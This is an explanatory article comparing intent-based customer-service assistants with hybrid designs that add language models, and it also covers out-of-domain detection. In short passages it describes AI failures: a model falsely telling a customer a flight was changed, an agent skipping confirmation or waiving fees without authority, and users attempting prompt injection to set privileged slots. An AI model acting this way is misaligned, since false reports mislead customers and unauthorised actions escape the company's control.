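# Adding generative language models to task-oriented assistants: what is gained in coverage and variety, and what is lost in reliability

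## How does an intent-based assistant work, and where does it fail?

A task-oriented assistant is a computer program that holds a conversation to do a defined job, such as moving a flight, blocking a lost card or setting a timer. Banks, airlines and phone companies use them in chat windows and on telephone lines, and they also run on smart speakers at home. For most of their history, these programs have worked from a fixed list of request types, called intents. An intent-based assistant sorts each message into one of these intents and then follows a programmed procedure. Companies have recently begun adding large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which write replies instead of choosing prewritten ones. What these models add and what they put at risk depend on how the older design works.

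That design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, credit GUS with the idea of the frame, a form whose blanks the program fills in by asking questions. Much of the early work was on air travel. *A conversational mode airline information and reservation system* (1980) describes a Bell Labs program that could conduct a complete spoken dialogue. In the early 1990s, American research groups competed in a project called ATIS to answer spoken questions from a shared extract of the Official Airline Guide. Researchers still use the ATIS questions as a test. The GUS design reached the general public around 2010 with Apple's Siri. Toolkits such as Google's Dialogflow and the open-source Rasa later let ordinary companies build similar assistants, and in 2018 Bank of America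 launched Erica, the assistant in its mobile app.

Take an invented airline whose chat assistant has 40 intents: change flight, cancel flight, flight status, add a bag, baggage allowance and so on. Forty is a fair size. Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots*, picked out 193 open-source assistants that did real work, and the middle half of them had between 9 and 21 intents. The largest had 210. (Erica has more than 700.) Three customers write to the airline:

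- Message A: "I need to move my flight to Friday"
- Message B: "can you stick me on the Friday one instead, same bag"
- Message C: "will my insulin survive the cold in the hold?"

A person at a check-in desk would handle any of these in a minute. The assistant completes A, may well get B wrong, and cannot help with C.

### Message A, step by step

The first component to handle the message is a classifier, a fairly small model that engineers have trained on example sentences for each intent. Given "I need to move my flight to Friday", it computes a raw score z for every intent on the list and, in the usual design, turns the scores into shares of a whole:

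p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_40))

The forty shares add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence score. If that score reaches a threshold set by the airline, the intent with that share counts as the match. Otherwise the message goes to the fallback, traditionally a reply such as "Sorry, I didn't understand." With a score of 0.94 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, "change flight" is the match (all the airline's numbers are imaginary). Google Cloud's documentation page *Intent matching* describes a rule of this kind in Dialogflow.

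Besides the intent, the assistant needs details to change a flight, and each detail has a slot, here the booking reference, the new date and the new departure. A second model, often trained jointly with the classifier, labels each word in the message as the beginning of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither. In this example it labels "Friday" as the new date, and a few lines of ordinary code convert that to 11 December.

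The dialogue manager then tracks the state of the conversation, which at this point consists of the intent, one filled slot and two empty ones, and selects the next action. Jurafsky and Martin describe the policy of early commercial systems as a simple loop that asks questions until all the slots are full, queries the database and reports back. So the airline's assistant sends a prewritten question, "What is your booking reference?", and the customer's answer fills the second slot. The assistant then searches the reservations database for seats on 11 December, finds flights at 9:40 and 17:15, and offers both.

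Before it changes the booking, the assistant asks the user to confirm. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the confidence score can determine the amount of checking. A system can reject a message with a low score, ask outright about a doubtful one ("Is that correct?"), include its interpretation in the next question when the score is high, and skip the check when the score is very high. An airline would presumably ask outright every time, because a wrong change costs money. After the user says yes, the program writes the new flight into the database. The assistant composes no sentences at any point, so its reply is a prepared one with the date and time filled in: "Done. You now leave on [date] at [time]."

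Erica handles payments similarly. In an example from American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, a customer types a request to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch. The program matches the request to a transfer, finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and memo line, and shows the result for confirmation.

### Messages B and C

A customer who writes "Can you stick me on the Friday one instead, same bag" is making the same request as in message A. But the sentence doesn't contain "flight", "change" or "move", and it does contain "bag", which is common in the training sentences for "add a bag". The assistant might score "add a bag" at 0.55 and "change flight" at 0.31. Since 0.55 is above the threshold, it would reply with the price of an extra suitcase. With a threshold of 0.6, it would apologize instead, even though it can carry out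 the request.

In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) measured how much this sort of rewording lowers accuracy. They trained a classifier on the ATIS flight questions and had staff rewrite a couple of hundred test questions as people might really ask them. Accuracy was 97.9% on the original questions, 77.8% on the paraphrases and 76.8% when staff only swapped in synonyms, such as "reserve a flight" for "book a flight". Adding machine-made paraphrases to the training data recovered much of the loss, raising both lower figures above 91%.

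More paraphrases would not help with "the Friday one", which makes sense only to a reader who has seen the list of flights a few lines up. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024), by Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues at the company behind Rasa, lists this among the standing faults of the design, since the classifier assigns a message to the same intent whatever came before it. Later stages can't easily correct this. In the toolkit as *Rasa* (2017) presented it, the dialogue manager received only the recognised intent and the extracted values, so it did not receive words like "instead" and "same". Developers can reduce the problem, for example by marking some intents in Dialogflow as likelier at certain points of a conversation, but Bocklisch and colleagues found that few had adopted classifiers that take in the whole history.

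*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often a working assistant turns away requests it could serve. It covers six months of messages to a German-language smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people, which used Dialogflow to sort intents. Between 6 and 7% of requests ended in the fallback, and the researchers labelled 3,030 distinct ones by hand. Most of these (70.56%) were background talk or television that the microphone had picked up, a problem a chat window does not have. Another 24.13% asked for something the assistant could do, and only 3.40% asked for something it could not. About four in five of the labelled messages that people meant for the watch were therefore within its abilities. This probably overstates how much the list of intents covered, since the watch's functions included a general-knowledge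 search, and Schneider and colleagues would likely have counted the insulin question as something it could do. Their count also leaves out messages that the classifier confidently sent to the wrong intent, because those never reach the fallback.

None of the airline's forty intents concerns medicines, but the classifier must still divide its probability among them. The highest score might go to "baggage allowance", perhaps 0.34, because the question contains the word "hold". That is below the threshold, so the customer reads "Sorry, I didn't understand. I can help with bookings, bags and check-in." The customer would have been worse off if "hold" had counted for a little more, because the assistant would have replied with the weight limit for a suitcase. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, also regard a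 wrong match as worse than a fallback, since a fallback at least prompts the user to try again or explains what the assistant covers.

Wrong matches are also common. Larson and colleagues built a test set with 150 intents, plus out-of-domain questions that fit none of them. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports that a standard trained classifier got 96.0% of the ordinary requests in this set right and caught 58.1% of the out-of-domain questions. It matched the rest to an intent anyway. Better detectors exist, but they only identify the questions that the airline's assistant can't answer.

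### Why the list is never long enough

The airline could add a "medicines in baggage" intent. Larson and colleagues gave each intent 100 training sentences, which they took to be what a team on a small budget can collect. At that rate, the existing list represents about 4,000 sentences, and the new intent would add another hundred. Somebody with medical knowledge has to approve the reply. Then the engineers have to test everything again, because adding an intent changes the scores of similar ones. Bocklisch and colleagues report that developers struggle to manage the list once it reaches several hundred intents, and that changes increasingly break conversations that used to work. They also note that customers tend to describe a situation rather than name a task on the list. For example, "I lost my wallet" might call for blocking a card or for replacing one.

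Erica is an example of how much work an intent-based assistant can take. According to CIO Dive, it could handle 200 to 250 types of question at launch and more than 700 seven years later, by which time the bank had made over 75,000 improvements, with a new round every two or three weeks.

All that work covers only the questions somebody has thought of. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained a classifier on the first app only. It scored 96.8% on the first app's requests and 0% on the second's, because it had no labels for them. Improving its accuracy on the first app's requests would not have changed that.

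An insulin intent handles only questions about insulin. The next customer may ask about a cello, a wedding cake or an urn of ashes. Each of these may come up only once a year, but the list of possible questions is endless. Larson and colleagues call such questions inevitable, since most users don't know the limits of what an assistant can do. Some developers try to list them anyway. Among the thousands of assistants that Masserini and colleagues gathered before making their selection, one had 1,515 intents. They found that the very large ones are typically question-and-answer programs that hold a fixed answer for each expected question and do nothing else.

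Prepared replies also become repetitive. A customer who rephrases the insulin question three times gets the same apology three times. Writers can supply alternative versions, but somebody must approve each one and correct them all when the baggage fee changes.

### What the rigidity buys

Apart from names, dates and prices that the program fills in, customers read only sentences that the company's staff wrote and could remove beforehand. The assistant can act only by running a programmed flow, so if no flow issues refunds, a customer cannot get one from it, however they word the request. The classifier does not change between rounds of training, so the same message at the same point in a conversation gets every customer the same intent and the same reply, though customers who word the same request differently may get different replies. Errors can also be traced. The log for the misread Friday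 message would show "add a bag, 0.55", from which an engineer could see that the classifier failed while the database and the flow worked. The engineer could then add the message to the examples for "change flight" and retrain the classifier.

The design is also accurate and fast when the assistant has a narrow, fixed list of intents. Rodrigues and Vas used the ATIS questions to compare a trained classifier with Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model that received the list of intents but no examples. The classifier got 95.9% right and the language model 84.1%, a gap the researchers attributed partly to the odd compound labels in ATIS. The classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per message, and the language model took about a second.

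Bank of America has kept this design for similar reasons. Hari Gopalkrishnan, its chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that even language models that avoid invention 98% of the time are not good enough, because a bank cannot be wrong in 2% of what it tells customers. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank was still building on Erica's original architecture, though the platform can take in newer models. Gopalkrishnan's comparison is a little unfair, since intent-based assistants make mistakes too. Bank of America (2025) says that "more than 98%" of users find the information they need, which may leave nearly 2% who do not. But these failures differ from invention, because a user who leaves Erica without an answer has usually not been told anything false, and a wrong match gives a true statement about something else, like the suitcase price given in reply to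 the request for the Friday flight.

### How a language model writes

Like the classifier, a language model computes shares that add up to 1, but it spreads them over a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments. Each share is the probability that a particular word comes next in the text. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word, while higher values give unlikely words more of a chance, so the same question can get differently worded answers. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts well how an enormous collection of real texts continues. That collection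 includes advice on storing insulin and flying with diabetes, so after "will my insulin survive the cold in the hold?" the likely next words form an answer, such as "freezing ruins insulin, so keep it in your cabin bag." The model can therefore answer a question that nobody at the airline foresaw, but it does so without the airline's approval, and it could just as fluently describe the airline's refrigerated lockers, whether or not it has any.

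## Where in the assistant can a language model be placed?

The airline's customers can be told about the imaginary refrigerated lockers only if the airline lets the model write replies, which it doesn't have to do. A language model can do several jobs in an assistant, from drafting material that staff check in advance to running the whole conversation, and its job determines which of its mistakes can reach customers. There are six main designs, and real products often combine several. Developers use the term "hybrid assistant" for one that keeps its programmed intents and flows and adds a language model.

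### Drafting offline

The most cautious design keeps the model out of the conversation. An author gives the model a question that the assistant can already answer, and the model drafts other ways of asking it. A person accepts or rejects each draft, and engineers add the accepted ones to the assistant's examples. The assistant handles customers' messages the same way it did before.

*Expanding Chatbot Knowledge in Customer Service* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a language model to reword customer questions, with data from a bank's working chatbot. The chatbot holds more than 3,000 questions with approved answers, matches each message to the nearest stored question and returns that question's answer. People had already supplied about 40 rewordings of each question. The researchers trained a small Chinese language model on this collection and had it reword 15 new customer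 questions. Five business experts accepted 37.9% of the rewordings when the model wrote them one at a time, 45.0% when it wrote twenty at once so that it could avoid repeating itself, and 84.0% when it also received the approved answer.

The answer helps because it contains things customers ask about that the original question leaves out. One stored question was how long a certificate takes. Its answer was that an electronic copy is issued within two hours and a paper one in three to eight working days, and the model used this to write "Can an electronic certificate be issued today?" In further tests on telecoms, loan and legal questions, with three different models, the experts accepted 28 to 62% of rewordings written without the answer and 62 to 88% of those written with it. These figures don't show how many more customers then got the right reply.

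In *Enhancing Pipeline-Based Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Foosherian, Purwins and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same way for a fictional private bank. It wrote ten valid requests to close an account, but they were too alike in length and formality. Its synonyms for "insolvent" included "impecunious" but not "skint". The researchers concluded that people would still have to review the output.

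At the airline, message A (move my flight to Friday) works as before. For message B (stick me on the Friday one), new training sentences might make the assistant rank "change flight" above "add a bag", but it would still have to ask which flight the customer means. Message C, about insulin, gets a reply only if somebody has prepared one. The airline could ask a model for two hundred baggage questions, and insulin would probably be among them. But somebody with medical knowledge must still approve the answer, so the model reduces the work of writing but not of checking.

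The remaining danger is that the reviewer will miss a bad draft. In one draft, the model reworded the certificate question as "I applied for the certificate, why haven't I received it yet?" A customer who writes that is complaining, and a list of processing times is a poor reply.

### Rewording prepared replies

Here the classifier and the flows select a prepared reply as usual. Just before the assistant sends it, a program passes the reply and the recent conversation to a language model and instructs the model to rephrase the reply without changing its meaning. Bocklisch and colleagues at Rasa give the example of a bank customer who wants to add a partner to a credit card. The prepared reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", becomes "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card."

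Commercial platforms commonly offer this option. According to Rasa's current overview of its assistant software, prepared text is the default, and developers can switch the option on for particular messages. Kore.ai has a similar feature, and its documentation page *Dynamic Conversations Features* lists settings for the temperature, the number of earlier customer messages the model receives, and instructions about tone or persona.

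No customer gets a substantive answer that they didn't get before. The customer who writes A gets a friendlier confirmation. The customer who writes B, if the classifier has chosen "add a bag", still gets the price of a suitcase, but better worded. The customer who writes C learns that the assistant can't help with questions about insulin. This is more useful than "Sorry, I didn't understand" because it shows that trying again is pointless.

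The model can also change what the reply means. It could turn "I can't help with questions about insulin in the hold" into "You can't put insulin in the hold", a rule the airline may not have. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that a rephrased reply may not preserve the exact meaning, and leave developers to decide whether the fluency is worth that risk. In a 2024 article about the feature, Rasa called the risk "slight" and added that structured replies might lose their format. Rewording also makes testing harder. An engineer can check a prepared reply against the expected text, but reworded replies are supposed to differ each time, so Rasa's *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* recommends that people check them by hand or that a second language model grade them. Hand-written variations, which Rasa's guide to an assistant's tone also offers, avoid the risk of a model changing the meaning.

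### Turning messages into commands

The model can also interpret the customer's messages without writing any replies. In the simplest version, it replaces the classifier, receiving the message with the list of intents and returning the name of one, as Claude Haiku did in the comparison by Rodrigues and Vas. This version gains little from the model's ability to follow a conversation, because the flow still receives only a single label for each message.

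Bocklisch and colleagues have the model write a short list of commands instead. Their program gives the model the conversation so far, a description of each flow and the slots that are still empty. The model can use seven commands: start a flow, cancel one, set a slot, ask the customer to choose between flows, make small talk, consult a knowledge base or hand the conversation to a person. Ordinary code checks the commands, updates the record of the conversation and runs the flow until it needs the customer's input, showing the customer only prepared text.

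Because the model reads the whole conversation, it can interpret replies that a classifier would rarely interpret correctly. When a customer answers "sadly" to the question "Are you traveling in economy class?", the model sets the economy slot to true. When another writes "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?", the model issues two commands, one to correct the amount and one to start the balance flow. Developers write descriptions of the flows instead of training sentences. Descriptions of hundreds of flows would overfill the model's input, so a search step first picks the flows whose descriptions best resemble the message. When this step picked twenty flows, the right one was always among them in the company's tests.

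This design suits message B best. If the earlier list contained one Friday flight, at 17:15, the model can start "change flight", set the date to 11 December and the departure to 17:15, and issue no command about the bag, since the bag stays the same. If there were two Friday flights, the model should leave the departure slot empty so that the flow prompts the customer for it. The design handles message A the same way. No flow fits message C, so the customer gets a prepared apology unless the airline has added a source of answers.

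The new failure is a wrong command. The model may pick the 9:40 flight when the customer meant the 17:15, and only the confirmation question can then prevent the wrong booking. The damage is limited because the model can't rewrite a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that this prevents users from getting around the company's rules through prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the developer's. That is true of the steps of a flow, but a customer could still try to talk the model into setting a slot such as "gold member" to true, so the flow should check such facts against the database.

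To test the design, Rasa built two versions of an assistant for a travel-rewards bank account and ran both through 71 conversations. The command version, which used GPT-4, passed 95.8% of them with 1,169 lines of code and data. The intent-based version passed 47.9% with 1,713 lines. The gap needs some discounting because Rasa sells the command design, the developers used the same 71 conversations as a guide while building both versions, and the tests varied what users did rather than how they phrased it. The tests are good evidence that the model copes with corrections, interruptions and changes of topic, but they don't show how either version would handle slang.

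### Answering when no intent matches

An airline with a working assistant may prefer to keep it and replace only the apology it gives when it can't understand a message. Messages that score below the classifier's threshold go to a language model, which writes a reply, and the rest go to the programmed flows as before. How well an assistant can tell the two cases apart is a separate problem, but the messages already show why it matters.

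Message A never reaches the model. Message C does, and the customer probably gets the cabin-bag advice, which nobody at the airline has approved. The outcome for message B depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the customer still gets the suitcase price, even though the model would have interpreted the request correctly. At 0.6, the message goes to the model. But if the airline hasn't connected the model to anything else, it can't change a booking. It may still write "Done, you're on the Friday flight", because such conversations usually continue that way, and the customer would then turn up at the airport without a seat.

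Developers can reduce the danger by letting the model choose among prepared replies instead of writing its own. Rasa's *Breaking Free from Intents* (2023) introduced a component that does this when the classifier's confidence is low. In its main example, a bank's assistant has invited a customer to visit a branch and the customer replies "I have a broken leg". A classifier would probably treat that as a medical matter and apologise. The model treated it as a reason the customer couldn't come and selected the reply that offers an alternative. When Rasa substituted six other reasons for staying at home, the model chose correctly for three with no examples and for five after a single example. Rasa promised that the component does not hallucinate (invent facts), which is true in the sense that staff have written every reply, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

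Foosherian and colleagues got a similar result using only an instruction. They gave GPT-4 four approved answers and told it to repeat the suitable one word for word, or to give a phone number if none fitted. It answered all five informal questions correctly. Five trials are very few, and because the model retypes the answer, the wording stays intact only if the model follows the instruction.

In the same trials, a customer interrupted a money transfer to ask where Germany is. GPT-4 answered and went back to the transfer, which the researchers counted as a benefit. Dhavalikar and Vijayan (2025), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Focused Conversational Assistants*, count similar behaviour as an error. Their first banking assistant, a single language model with detailed instructions, answered a question about how banking had changed since Covid, which they wanted it to refuse. It also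 gave unrealistic advice on lowering a loan's interest rate. When a customer reported a transaction that looked fraudulent, it started to diagnose the problem instead of helping the customer freeze the account.

Their remedy reverses this design, so the model writes only when an intent matches. A trained classifier sorts messages into 19 intents in four groups. Greetings and similar messages get fixed replies. Critical requests, such as blocking online banking or reporting a transaction the customer didn't make, go to ordinary programs, which keep the sensitive data away from the model. Less critical ones, such as how to get a loan, go to Llama 2, an open model the researchers ran on their own machines. Out-of-domain questions get a fixed reply, so the model never receives them.

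The classifier, trained on a thousand examples of out-of-domain questions, had an F1 score (which combines missed and false matches) of 99.4% on test questions. The written replies did less well, with average ratings between 2.8 and 3.95 out of 5, depending on the intent, from three people who played customers. Dhavalikar and Vijayan did not measure how often the new version repeated the old errors. At the airline, their assistant would handle A by program, might still misread B, and would turn C away.

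### Answering from documents

In the next design, the model writes replies from the company's own documents. A search program finds the few passages closest to the customer's question, for example in the airline's baggage rules and conditions of carriage, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer only from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its aim is retrieval grounding, meaning that an approved passage supports every statement in the reply.

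On its own, this design can only give information. For message A, it would retrieve the rules for changing a flight but would not change the flight. Message B contains almost no useful search terms. The design is meant for messages like C. If the baggage rules have a paragraph on medicines, the customer gets the airline's own policy in an answer to the question they asked, without anyone having had to anticipate it. The same design can handle the cello and the urn of ashes without extra work if the documents cover them.

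For this reason, companies usually attach document search to a system that can act. *Control in Hybrid Chatbots* (Rüdel and Leidner, 2023) describes an early commercial example, the platform of the German company Kauz. A rule engine first tries to answer from hand-built fact sheets about products and procedures, and it grades each match. If a customer asks for chocolate containing nuts and the fact sheets mention chocolate but not its contents, the engine marks the information as "supportive" but not "conclusive". The operator decides whether a language model, working from company documents, takes over in such cases or only when the engine finds nothing relevant.

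Rüdel and Leidner arrange such systems by degree of control, from one that returns only stored answers to a person typing into ChatGPT. More control takes more preparation, so they suggest that a company write and annotate answers to its most important questions and let the model answer the rest from the documents. They add that the model is unlikely to invent anything, or that its inventions will matter little, as long as all the material comes from the company's documents. Rüdel founded Kauz, and the paper contains no measurements to support this claim. Its introduction also mentions a problem for the claim, that an answer can connect true pieces of information in a misleading way. For example, if the airline's documents include a page on refrigerated cargo for drug companies, a search for insulin and cold could well return it, and the model could then tell a passenger that the hold is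 refrigerated.

In Rasa's current software, the search is one of the commands the model can issue. The instructions in *LLM Command Generators*, a page of Rasa's 2026 documentation, tell the model to search only when no flow fits and to start a flow when unsure between the two. With that combination, the assistant changes the booking in response to message B and answers message C from the baggage rules.

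### Running the whole conversation

In the last design, the model handles the whole conversation. The airline writes instructions in plain language and describes a set of tools, which are programs the model can call, such as "find booking", "search flights" and "change booking". At each turn the model produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call with its details filled in. A program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues until it replies to the customer. Developers call such a system an agent.

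For message A the model would look up the booking, search for Friday seats, offer them, ask for confirmation and make the change. Message B is no harder. For message C it could search the documents or answer from its training. It could also serve a customer who wants the first Friday flight with a cabin allowance big enough for a cool box, a request that joins two intents in a way no flow provides for. However, the order of the steps now depends on the model. In a programmed flow, the code puts the confirmation question before the change. An agent asks the question because its instructions tell it to, and it may sometimes skip it or waive a fee without authority.

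Rasa (2023) argued against agents for companies because a company wants to help with a known list of things by the same rules every time, while an agent in effect gives customers "free reign" over internal systems. By 2026, Rasa had built agents into its own product. Its documentation describes "sub agents", still in a test version, that choose their own tools but run only as a step inside a programmed flow. One kind, for open-ended tasks, also decides when it has finished.

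Other companies start with a language model and add fixed steps. Since December 2025, Salesforce, which sells a platform for customer-service agents, has steered users from its older agent builder to a new one with "Hybrid Reasoning" and scripts. In a notice on its *Legacy Guide*, Salesforce says the new builder gives companies more control over what the agent does. *Banking Done Right* (2025) presents a system in which several agents carry out core operations for a retail bank, with the regulator's approval. Fixed checks limit what the agents may do, and a person must confirm the operations.

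### The designs side by side

| Design | Who writes the words the customer reads | What decides on actions | Messages handled better | Failures that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting offline | Staff, some of it from the model's drafts | Programmed flows | B sometimes; C if somebody foresaw it | A bad draft gets past the reviewer |
| Rewording replies | The model, from staff's text | Programmed flows | None solved; C gets a clearer refusal | Changed meaning, lost details |
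| Commands | Staff | The model picks the flow and fills slots; the flow does the rest | B | Wrong flow or wrong detail; a slower reply |
| Model when no intent matches | Staff if an intent matches, otherwise the model | Programmed flows | C | Invented facts; reports of actions that never happened; off-topic replies |
| Documents | The model, from company documents | Nothing, unless combined with flows | C, if the documents cover it | Wrong passages, or true passages wrongly joined |
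| Whole conversation | The model | The model, within the limits of its tools | B and C, and requests that combine several tasks | All of the above, plus skipped checks and unauthorised actions |

### Should the intents go?

Four of these designs can keep the list of intents as it is, and developers disagree about whether they should. Alan Nichol of Rasa, a co-author of the paper on commands, has argued against intents since Rasa's *It's about time we get rid of intents* (2019). In *Breaking Free from Intents*, he writes that using a language model to power an intent-based assistant "is like driving a Ferrari on 10 mph roads". He argues that people don't think in intents, and that a message like "not zelle. a normal transfer" (Zelle is an American payment service) is hard to assign to one, although anybody who has read the previous message understands it. A capable model understands it too,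 but if the assistant then reduces that understanding to one label from a list, it loses what made the model worth using.

People who would keep intents mostly don't dispute this description of language, but they care about what a company can control. Foosherian and colleagues want to keep the older design because its designers can trace an unwanted reply to its cause, and because companies have already connected it to their systems and settled its privacy arrangements. For Dhavalikar and Vijayan, an explicit intent sends a report of fraud straight to the program that deals with it. Intents also give managers a simple count of what customers ask for. Nichol himself grants part of the case, writing in Rasa's 2023 announcement that intents "work perfectly well for straightforward cases", such as a plain request to transfer money.

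Much of the disagreement is about whether intents or flows provide the control. If flows do, an assistant can drop intents and lose little, because a log of commands is as easy to read as a log of intents, and a company can still count how often each flow starts. This seems right to me for actions, and the command design is the evidence for it.

But intents do not disappear entirely. A command to start the "change flight" flow sorts the message into a request type much as a classifier would, and the airline still has to describe its flows clearly enough for the model to tell similar ones apart. The gains are that the model reads the whole conversation, can issue several commands at once and needs no training sentences.

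The argument for intent classifiers that has held up best is speed. A trained classifier is several hundred times faster than a language model, and most messages to an airline are probably as plain as message A. Rasa still criticises rivals in its marketing for "bolting" language models onto old intent-based systems, yet its own software lets developers run an intent classifier beside the model. Under the default settings in Rasa's documentation, the program doesn't call the language model if the classifier has already started a flow or filled the slot the assistant was asking about. If a developer changes the settings so that both always run, and they disagree about which flow to start, Rasa uses the classifier's choice.

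That rule repeats the earlier mistake with message B. If the airline has kept its classifier for "add a bag", a score of 0.55 may be enough to start the bag flow, even though the model reads the message correctly. The airline would do better to use the classifier only for requests that customers word in a few predictable ways, such as flight status, and to leave bags and changes to the model.

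## How does the assistant recognise a question outside its domain?

An assistant that splits work between programmed flows and a language model needs a program to sort the messages, and that program can make two kinds of mistake. A miss occurs when it classifies the insulin question as a baggage request, so the language model, which could have answered, never receives it. A false alarm occurs when it classifies "I need to move my flight to Friday" as something no flow covers and sends it to the language model, which may say it has changed the flight when it hasn't.

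Larson and colleagues could treat a false alarm as the lesser mistake, because it led only to a fallback. In a hybrid assistant, it can send a routine request to the component that invents things, so the airline has to watch both error rates:

- miss rate = out-of-domain questions that the assistant matches to an intent ÷ all out-of-domain questions
- false-alarm rate = ordinary requests that the assistant treats as out-of-domain ÷ all ordinary requests

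An assistant can bring its false-alarm rate to zero by accepting every message, or its miss rate to zero by rejecting every message. The number of errors also depends on how many messages are out-of-domain. If 100 messages in 1,000 are, a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% produce similar numbers of errors, with 40 misses and 45 false alarms. Most papers report recall, the share of out-of-domain questions that a system catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate.

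Out-of-domain questions are much harder to catch when they resemble requests the assistant can serve. "Who won the match last night?" is a far question, because it has nothing to do with air travel. The insulin question is a near one, because it concerns baggage and shares the word "hold" with requests the assistant can serve. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues showed in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) that classifiers reputed to be robust did badly on near questions, especially when the intents were alike and had few training sentences. Researchers can easily produce near questions by taking a collection of requests to one kind of business, training the classifier on some of the intents, and using messages from the intents they left out as the out-of-domain questions.

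### The classic test

Larson and colleagues' test set, which other researchers named CLINC150 after the team's company, Clinc, contains 23,700 short messages written by paid online workers. Of these, 22,500 belong to the 150 intents, which cover ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. The other 1,200 fit none of them, for example "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Some are failed attempts to write a message for one of the intents. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics that the team found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the messages that the team requested as out-of-domain really were, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

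In a 2019 test, the best classifier on ordinary requests used BERT, a small language model from Google that engineers train further for a particular task. With a confidence threshold, it got 96% of ordinary requests right and caught 52% of the out-of-domain questions, while Dialogflow caught 27%. Another method was to add a 151st intent, "out of scope", with its own training sentences, which somebody has to write and check. With this method, the share of out-of-domain questions BERT caught rose from 40% with 100 such sentences to 59% with 250, while Rasa's classifier reached 66%.

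CLINC150 is easier than real use in some ways. Each message has one intent and stands alone, so there are no messages like "stick me on the Friday one", which depend on earlier ones. The test set also has a fixed share of out-of-domain questions, 1,000 in 5,500, which affects how the methods compare.

### A confidence threshold

The oldest method, which the airline already uses, rejects a message when its largest share is below a set value. But the shares only compare the intents with one another. If an assistant has three intents and a message gets raw scores of 12, 9 and 9, the formula turns these into shares of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. A second message with scores of 2, −1 and −1 gets the same shares, although it fits every intent much worse. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) warns that people often mistake such shares for confidence, and that a message unlike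 anything in the training data can still get a share close to 1.

No single threshold suits every assistant. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, trained the same kind of classifier on six collections of requests, hid half of the intents each time, and set the threshold at 0.9. It caught 42.5% of the near questions in BANKING77, a public collection of bank customers' questions, and 86.3% in messages from a real telecoms assistant. The telecoms figure is higher partly because that classifier had only about five training sentences per intent, against 130 for the bank, and so was seldom confident about anything. Its F1 score on ordinary requests was 66.3%, against 92.7% for the bank.

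An airline therefore has to choose its threshold by testing on its own messages, and test again after each round of training. The question-answering system in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.85, which operators can change. When a score falls below the threshold, the system either asks the user to rephrase or rewrites the message itself and tries again. Asking takes the customer a few seconds, but it is often better than guessing.

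Training on altered sentences can also help the classifier recognise messages outside its intents. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) deleted the keywords from ordinary training sentences or replaced them with random letters, then labelled the results as out-of-domain. For example, "looking for a gaming laptop" became "looking for a RTYUH". This discourages the classifier from matching a message on its sentence pattern alone. Across six datasets, mostly from shopping assistants, average recall rose from 38% to 49%.

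### Distance from known examples

A classifier turns each message into a list of several hundred numbers before it scores the intents. Engineers can treat this list as a point in space, where training tends to place messages with similar meanings close together. The insulin question might be closer to "baggage allowance" than to any other intent and still be far from it, which engineers can see from the distance but not from the shares.

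The simplest method is to find the example question closest to the user's message. The assistant in *KumbhDoot* (2026), built for crowds at mass gatherings, compares each message with about 520 example questions for 26 intents in English, Hindi and Marathi. It picks the intent of the closest example and records the similarity score as a measure of how good the match was.

A better measure allows for the fact that some intents vary more than others. Mahalanobis distance does this, and in its simplified form the formula is:

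d = √( (x₁ − c₁)² / s₁² + (x₂ − c₂)² / s₂² + … )

Here x is the new message, c is the centre of an intent's examples, and s is the spread of those examples in each direction. If the examples spread by 4 units in one direction and 1 in another, a message 4 units from the centre gets a distance of 1 in the wide direction, which is normal, and 4 in the narrow one, which suggests that it may not belong to the intent. The full formula also accounts for directions that vary together.

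*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that this method beat the others by a wide margin on three collections. But the program has to estimate the spread from examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that the method does poorly when each intent has only a few examples, and proposes a steadier estimate for such cases. The airline would need something like it when it added the "medicines in baggage" intent with five example sentences.

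*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) splits each intent's examples into two clusters, since people ask for the same thing in different ways. It draws a boundary around each cluster and rejects any message that falls outside all of them. The model that represents each message as a point has 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of a large language model's. With a quarter of CLINC150's intents known and the rest hidden, the method's F1 score on out-of-domain questions was 95.0%, compared with 59.3% for a plain threshold. With three quarters known, the scores were 87.1% and 63.9%.

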